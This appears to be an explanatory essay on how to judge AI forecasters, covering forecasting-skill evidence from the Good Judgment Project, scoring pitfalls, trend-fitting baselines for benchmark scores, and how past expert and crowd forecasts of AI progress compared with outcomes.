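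The top score in a large field probably overstates the winner's skill, an effect Paleka and colleagues call a winner's curse. Contestants who gamble to come first make it worse. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who gambled in this way and also favoured answers that few competitors were likely to give.

### Whether skill lasts

The best evidence that some people really are better forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped run. From 2011 its volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. The organisers then put the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

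If the winners had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the next season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* mentions some falling back, but says that roughly 70% stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept only about 2% of them there.

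This result is harder to interpret because superforecasters spent the following year in elite teams with other superforecasters. Mellers and her colleagues accept that the project partly discovered this skill and partly created it. Researchers also dispute how much teamwork helps. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the project's data and challenged an earlier finding that teams and training had improved people's ability.

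Correlations between scores at different times show how well a past record predicts a future one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), drawing on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a year-to-year figure of 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected others, which vary a lot:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the questions, 515 people in the Good Judgment Project | 0.75 |
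| Rank by Brier score in successive seasons of that project | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Rank by earnings in successive seasons of its prediction markets | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Two sets of questions in a later tournament, 326 volunteers | 0.36 |
| Two sets of questions in the same tournament, 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 0.54 |

The highest correlation comes from splitting questions from the same seasons at random, so a hunch that suited those seasons would have helped on both halves. This would be a poor way to test people who forecast AI progress, since anyone who expected rapid progress would do well on both halves of a fast year. The lower correlations between seasons are a better guide. They suggest that skill lasts, but that a single season's ranking also contains a lot of luck.

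Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and in the Good Judgment Project they skipped about two-thirds of the possible forecasts. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, warn that people probably pick subjects they know or questions that look easy, which makes their average scores look too good. A simple correction is to standardise the scores by measuring how far each person scored above or below the others on the same question.

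Item response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, go further by estimating people's skill and the properties of the questions together. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, use a model of the form

y = b + λθ + e

Here y is the probability a person gave to what happened, converted to a scale without upper or lower limits. The person's skill is θ, and b is how easy the question was at the time of the forecast. Questions usually get easier as their closing date approaches. How strongly the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones is λ, and e is random error.

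Merkle and colleagues used data from 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions. They took ten random forecasts from each person in a small group, estimated the person's skill from them, and compared the result with an estimate from 66 other forecasts. The two estimates' correlation averaged 0.48 with plain Brier scores, 0.59 with standardised ones and 0.73 with the model.

The 0.73 shows only that the Merkle model's early estimates agree with its later ones. The model also penalises confident mistakes lightly, so it can favour people who take risks. Bo and colleagues tested whether its estimates predict accuracy by following 130 of the forecasters into a fourth year. Brier scores from the first three years explained 37% of the variation in fourth-year Brier scores, while the Merkle model's estimates explained 7%. A model that Bo and colleagues built around the Brier score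 explained 39%. So for people with a long record, a complicated model adds little to a plain average of their Brier scores.

Roughly estimating someone's skill may not require a long record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Test scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. People who scored in the top 20% forecast about as well as known superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. According to Telling the Future, an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Such a test is useful for choosing a panel, but not for deciding which of two well-known AI forecasters to believe.

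### Whether it carries over to AI

Skill at forecasting elections and wars may not help much with language models. Even between areas of politics, skill carried over only modestly in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between experts' performance inside and outside their own specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

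AI questions also differ from the ones that made superforecasters' reputations. Of the 157 questions in the main dataset that Bo and colleagues used, 120 ended with the status quo unchanged, so being slow to expect change usually helped. On AI abilities in recent years, the same habit would often have misled people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

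Surprising outcomes also make forecasting skill harder to measure. Bo and colleagues' statistical model fitted poorly on 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, but on only 7 of the 120 where it didn't, and the poorly fitted questions did little to separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. When almost everyone is surprised, the few who aren't may have understood something or may simply like bold predictions, and one question isn't enough to tell which. A question about a new AI ability is nearly always about a change, so these results from politics may make AI forecasters look easier to rank than they are.

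*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, suggests with only 40% confidence that expertise may help enough in machine learning to make it worth recruiting professionals in the field who enjoy forecasting. The suggestion is sensible, but expertise doesn't replace a record of accuracy. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, researchers' citation records had little or no relationship with their accuracy.

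The political evidence makes it plausible that some people are consistently better at forecasting AI, because forecasting draws on lasting abilities. But we can identify those people only if they make many forecasts about AI itself.

### Quicker tests

Forecasters can be scored before the answers are known by how close they are to the crowd's average. Crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members, so someone who stays near the average is probably accurate too. In one study of geopolitical forecasts that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, when two people were compared, the one closer to the crowd on 30 questions went on to be more accurate about 65% of the time. This method is risky for AI forecasts because, when the crowd underestimates progress, it penalises the people who predicted that progress correctly.

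Carlini's August 2023 game about GPT-4 quickly scores forecasts against real answers. Players see a task, such as choosing the best move in a chess position or decoding a Python program, and state the probability that GPT-4 gets it right. The game reports their log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. It also shows how overconfident they were and how they compare with other players.

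Always saying 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. A results page from Carlini lists other players' average loss on 28 questions, and it was worse than 0.69 on 26 of them. The two exceptions were questions about the capital of France and an integration problem. Across all 28 questions the average was 1.40, about what someone would get by giving the correct outcome a 25% chance every time.

The same page shows how a few confident mistakes can ruin a score. It records the results of one player, who was about 99.9% sure on 13 questions and got 10 of them right. The three mistakes account for 60% of the player's total loss.

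Carlini asks readers to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, and reasonable expectations will do badly on a set chosen for surprise. Some players may also have clicked through carelessly. The results therefore don't show that people know less than nothing about language models. Twenty-eight questions are also too few for fine comparisons. With s = 0.25, the smallest Brier difference they can reliably detect is about 0.13.

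The game's main limit is that it tests knowledge of a model that already exists. Knowing current models well is probably necessary for forecasting the next ones, but a player could do well by having used GPT-4 a lot and still have no idea what the next model will do.

The format would work better before a release. Someone could write 200 tasks, collect probabilities, and run the tasks on the new model on its first day. All 200 answers would still depend on how good that one model was, so the organisers would need to repeat the exercise with several models. Developers release models often, so a forecaster could build a useful record in two or three years.

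### Predictions made in advance and records assembled later

Most well-known people who talk about the future of AI have never entered a forecasting contest. Their records consist of posts, interviews and talks, which someone has to turn into forecasts afterwards. This is often the only way to judge what people expected ten years ago, but whoever does it has a great deal of influence over the result.

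The most obvious danger is judging a forecaster on a selection of their predictions. Someone who makes 40 predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true, is almost certain to get at least ten right. An admirer can list those ten, a critic can list ten failures, and both lists will be accurate. When forecasters register their predictions in advance, the number of attempts is public. A record compiled afterward needs a similar safeguard, such as including every prediction posted on one blog between two dates.

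Even this doesn't remove the best-of-many problem, because people tend to look up the records of forecasters already famous for being right. Fame isn't a good sign of skill either. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's study of political experts, those more in demand as advisers and commentators tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

Vague wording also makes some old predictions hard to score. In a review of long-range forecasts, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, quotes an easily checked prediction from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The review contrasts it with one from 1964 about a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval". Judges could disagree about whether a library database counts, because "wide access" is open to interpretation.

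Vague probabilities are worse, because a few generous readings can decide a comparison. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.81 when the phrase is read as 10% and 0.01 when it is read as 90%. That gap of 0.8 is sixteen times the average difference that takes 196 questions to detect.

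Forecasters who grade themselves can also excuse their misses. *Forecasting tournaments* describes two common excuses: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. The second is especially tempting with AI, because many abilities that failed to appear by one date did appear later. A forecaster who predicted 2023 for an ability that arrived in 2026 was right that it would appear but wrong about the date, and someone else should decide how much credit that deserves.

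Software can now do much of this work. A language model could read everything a person has published, extract each statement about the future, rewrite it as a question with a deadline, assign a probability and look up the answer. The main advantage is completeness, since someone collecting predictions by hand may keep only the memorable ones.

Paleka and colleagues examined sets of forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles after the events. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the questions contained clues to their answers. On one set, even simple classifiers got over 80% of the yes/no questions right. The team roughly estimated that more than 90% of that set was too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. A program that looks for predictions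 about AI by starting from abilities that have appeared would favour optimists in the same way.

Hindsight can also affect how a model interprets a vague sentence. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, and the model normally denied knowledge of later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting that month between the American and Chinese presidents. They concede that it could have guessed the date from earlier news. Still, telling a model to ignore what happened next does not guarantee that it will interpret "might" as a reader would have at the time.

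Looking up the answers also introduces errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated method. Under the log score, such errors mainly lower the scores of forecasters who were confident and right. If someone gives 99.9% to the correct answer on 100 questions and the judge records the wrong answer for two of them, the average score falls from about 0 to −0.14. Someone who gave 97% each time would score higher, at −0.10.

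Two people can assemble a forecaster's record fairly by extracting the predictions independently, without knowing who made them, and publishing the full list, including the predictions they couldn't judge. For each vague statement, they should record a range of probabilities and calculate the score at both ends. If a forecaster beats a rival at one end of the range and loses at the other, the record can't show which was better.

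## What trend-fitting can predict without a human forecaster

A forecaster can beat every rival and still do no better than a formula that extends past scores. Such a formula provides a baseline forecast that a skilled person should beat. Choosing the data and the curve takes some judgement, but after that anyone can compute the forecast. Researchers have built baselines from the computing power used in training, release dates, and written descriptions of tasks.

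### From computing power to a score

The best-known success came from OpenAI. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, staff predicted its final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power and staff fitted a, b and c to the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing anyone used. The prediction was very accurate.

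OpenAI also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Before training finished, staff registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They had found that, approximately,

−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive. Suppose k is 0.15 and the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which means a typical pass rate of 14%. Using a thousand times the computing power multiplies the 2 by 1000^(−0.15), or about 0.35. The result is 0.71, which means a typical pass rate of 49%.

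Staff set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

This partly answers Wei's doubt that a smooth measure can predict an all-or-nothing one, since a program either works or it doesn't. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The small models therefore already had some of the ability, and the formula can't predict an ability that they lack completely.

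Trends can also reverse. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did better, so a line fitted to the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

The research group Epoch AI tested the step from computing power to scores on models from many developers. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 sizes of model from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of computing power. It uses an S-curve,

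score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

where x is the logarithm of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer balanced model size and data. The curve starts near zero, rises steeply and levels off near 100%. To test it, the researchers hid the most powerful models, fitted the curve to the others, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

For overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, the mean error was 6 percentage points when predicting one order of magnitude ahead, and it grew for predictions further ahead. Single tasks were much less predictable. The error was below 10% for over half of them but far larger for some. Averaging over many tasks hides this, because abrupt rises at different scales add up to a smooth one. This smoothing doesn't help to predict one particular ability.

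Epoch AI also found that the method needs some progress to extrapolate from, and a small calculation shows why. If one model scores 1% and another with ten times the computing power scores 2%, an S-curve through those points predicts 14% after a further thousandfold increase in computing power. If the second model had scored 3%, which would take only one more lucky answer on a test of a hundred questions, the prediction would be 47%.

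Multiple-choice tests add another problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models put on the wrong options. A model's probability for the right option might rise steadily from 20% to 30%, but if its probability for one wrong option rises from 15% to 35% at the same time, its answer changes from right to wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of every option.

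### Abilities that today's models don't show

Before an ability appears, there is almost no trend to fit a curve to. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), got some signal from weaker models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, and more training examples lower that scale further. The researchers measured how the scale changes with the number of examples and used the pattern to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear with only a prompt.

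In some cases this method correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. That is far less than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval predictions, but the method covers the case that OpenAI had to exclude. It requires a stock of training examples and a way to score the answers, which are easy to get for arithmetic but hard to get for planning a party.

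### From a release date to a score

Most developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, and the same amount produces a much stronger model than it used to. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 training operations, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Release dates are public and reflect both larger training runs and better methods.

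Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best benchmark score any model will have reached. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from computing power or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

The researchers tried two measures of general ability. One is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier research found that PC-1 accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

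For the backtest, the team divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the best models, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
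|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The team used release date and Elo for its real forecasts because nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, while many lack the scores needed for PC-1. Forecasts a year ahead would probably have larger errors than those in the table, since some of the test periods lasted only two months.

In February 2025 the team forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering, where a human expert scores 1. One set of forecasts assumed a simple scaffold and the other the best publicly known scaffold.

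| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score at the start of 2026 was about 81%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, a respectable error for a forecast made eleven months ahead. The forecast for simple scaffolds was 20 points too low, as the same model scored about 74% with a minimal scaffold.

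Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecasts did prove too cautious for simple scaffolds, but not for the best ones. When they wrote, changing the scaffold could raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62%. By the end of 2025, the scaffold made a difference of only about 7 points, probably because models could now do much of what a good scaffold used to do for them.

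The other two forecasts are harder to check. Companies allow different numbers of attempts when they report Cybench scores, and few report RE-Bench at all. The team's forecast for when agents would match the expert score on RE-Bench was also very imprecise, with a central date of December 2026 and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Even an accurate score can overstate an ability. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The code passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

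### How to turn a trend into a forecast that a person must beat

A trend line gives a single score, while a forecaster gives probabilities. To compare them, someone has to add a range of error to the line. If the forecast of 87% has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, as in the backtest, it implies these probabilities for the best score on SWE-bench Verified:

| Question about January 2026 | Baseline | A more cautious person | What happened |
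|---|---|---|---|
| Will it be at least 80%? | 77% | 70% | Yes |
| Will it be at least 85%? | 58% | 35% | No |
| Will it be at least 90%? | 38% | 15% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.18 | 0.08 | |

The hypothetical cautious person comfortably beats the baseline, but all three answers depend on one score, so this is little more than a single success. A fairer baseline would also have a wider error, because its forecasts are for nearly a year ahead. Doubling the standard deviation lowers its probabilities to 64%, 54% and 44%.

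Contest organisers should publish the scoring method, the data, the curve and the error range before anyone submits a forecast.

### From a description of the task to a score

A language model can guess a score without fitting a curve to earlier scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task and the testing method, leaving out the dataset's name and the results. Other models then predicted the score from the description alone. The collection is called EvalCast (PRECOG in an earlier version).

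GPT-5 had the smallest mean error, at 14.7 points out of 100 on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always predicting the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0, so GPT-5's errors were about a third smaller. Its training data ended before the 2025 papers came out, so the data could not have included their results. Its error was almost as low on new datasets (15.1) as on established ones (14.7).

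Forecasts with an error of 15 points are too imprecise to predict whether a model will pass a particular mark. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, especially when the scores were far apart. This could help predict which of two abilities will appear first, if later models master the task that is easier for today's models sooner than the other. EvalCast doesn't test this, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o already existed.

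In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions. Their mean error was 19.6, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better than the students. Twenty predictions each are too few to rank the students, but the trial suggests that a language model's guess is a harder baseline to beat than the average.

### When the trend changes pace

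All these methods assume that the past relationship will continue. That assumption has failed even for loss, the most regular trend in the field. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in the record that OpenAI published that November and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

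Extending the earlier trend line from a loss of 0.90 gives a wait of more than six years to reach 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At the later rate, the same drop takes about eleven months.

The size of the change is uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's estimate that the loss has fallen between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how the trend is fitted. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the older part of the record. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Zvi doubts this. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing,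 and people outside OpenAI had no way to fit a curve to either.

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 don't conflict with this. They covered what one training method would achieve with more computing power, while the 2026 record shows what happened over time, as methods and budgets changed. A developer can predict the effect of more computing power quite well and still be surprised by results over time.

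Nor does a change in loss bring an equal change in abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss record in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its text-prediction training. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

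| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who used only loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and expected almost no difference between the other three. GPT-4.5 is third on the index, and o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o. Any rule for predicting abilities from loss therefore also has to account for the later training.

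*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) found a similar problem in small models. It compared 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, trained on different data or in different ways. Perplexity was a misleading guide to which versions would do better after fine-tuning.

Broader indices have changed pace at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Testing curves on unseen data is also a good way to choose one for a baseline, because it selects for accurate prediction instead of a close fit to the past. This method can detect a change of pace only after some data from the new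 period have arrived.

People outside the companies also get those data late. METR studied Anthropic's progress using internal information and concluded that capabilities had been growing about twice as fast since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The unreleased models showed that this argument was wrong. A baseline built from public scores can therefore already be out of date when someone computes it.

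### Abilities without a benchmark

Fitting a curve requires a series of past scores, and many of the most important abilities have none. To fit a trend for planning a party, someone must first write a test and run it on several models. If the first models all fail, the few scores above zero will be as uninformative as the 1% and 2% in the earlier example. None of these methods can predict when an ability will appear if nobody tests for it, and Pachocki has warned that OpenAI may not be testing for the next important abilities.

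Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4, and that we would learn little about those early models from most modern tests. Many series of benchmark scores therefore cover only a few years. An index can join these series, but we can't tell from its value which new things a model can do.

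Extending a benchmark trend to real work adds another source of error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's task-length measure, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of tasks that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and the work that staff choose to hand over may not show the limit of what a model can do. Still, this is the right comparison for predicting usefulness rather than test scores.

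### Which laboratory gets there first

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score of any model, so their method can be right without identifying the company that achieves it. A single trend line for the whole field can also miss a change in which company leads. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates Epoch AI's capability index by company and finds that the field's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

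Extending each company's trend line separately gives a baseline prediction of which company will first reach the required level. Suppose that company A's line reaches that level in June and company B's in September, and that each date has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of four months. The difference between the dates then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 months, which gives A a 70% chance of being first.

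Such a calculation is better than giving every company the same chance, and anyone who claims to know which company will lead should have to beat it. It would have done badly in mid-2025, when OpenAI had already sped up and nothing in Anthropic's public scores showed that Anthropic was about to speed up too.

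## What panels and crowds of forecasters got right and wrong

People can forecast anything they can describe, even when there are no past scores from which to draw a trend line. Since 2016 researchers have put questions about AI to several large groups, and many of the forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Most of the questions were about test scores, because those are the easiest to settle.

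### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked superforecasters what the best scores would be a year later on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Test | Score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
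|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. They expected a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was 43. They had some reason for caution, because the test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the superforecasters did, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected less than he did.

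In mid-2022 he published his own forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, a little below his central guess, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, a little above it. But he had just seen how far the previous year's forecasts fell short, and two results are too few to tell whether he had learned to forecast these tests or had just raised his numbers by about the right amount.

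Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI results, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

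| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the full set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depend on the pace of progress, so each group's errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

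Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant, so superforecasters presumably did better on subjects other than AI. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not simply doubtful about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

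The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which both formulas predict well. "No change" would have been a very inaccurate forecast for MATH, so the formulas' success on these questions is only weak evidence that they can predict AI progress.

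Both groups in the tournament may have underestimated future abilities partly because they expected small training runs. They predicted that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, a forecast that is still unresolved. A reader of Planned Obsolescence noticed that the experts had started much higher and came down after discussion with the superforecasters. The blog called the final figures far too low in 2023.

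### A crowd that expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey on the website AI Digest. Most of them came through its newsletter or its posts on X. They were fairly junior, and they expected a lot of AI: half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports these medians:

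| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
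| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores, and much better than those from 2021, but some of their accuracy is accidental. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which had raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% in the table combines the first group's forecasts, which were too low, with those of the larger second group, which were slightly too high.

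Some of the results are also less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it.

Comparing the crowd with a formula is a fair test, and on this evidence the 421 people forecast roughly as well as a well-chosen curve. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues' trend-fitting method gave forecasts of 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, assuming the best public scaffolds. The crowd's medians were 88% and 62%, so the formula was slightly closer on both. The crowd was much closer on RE-Bench, where the formula's forecast of 0.73 was for a simple scaffold.

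Judging by the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote, they were wrong about Cybench partly because many expected companies not to publish high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what companies would announce, and companies did publish high scores.

About a third of the respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, the ranges contained it 77% of the time. Carlini's readers did much worse, with ranges that were far too narrow. Revenue was the exception. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion.

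The survey had one group of questions closer to abilities. OpenAI rated its models' danger in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, and people gave the probability that each rating would rise one level during 2025:

| Area | Change | Median probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
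| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three valid questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the score from answering 50% each time. A model could earn OpenAI's "high" rating for weapons by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving real help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters rightly doubted the first, but they also underestimated the second, as the biosecurity experts had in the study published that July. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so forecasters had to predict its judgement as well as its models' abilities.

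### The leaderboard

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came fourteenth. Three people from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, also made their places public. Jonas Vollmer was 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where they expected more progress than the crowd, and on public concern, where they expected less. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case by predicting too much progress.

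Kokotajlo's ranking shows how much the timing of a forecast matters. He placed 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who, like him, answered before o3. People who answered later had an advantage in the overall ranking because they could read more news first.

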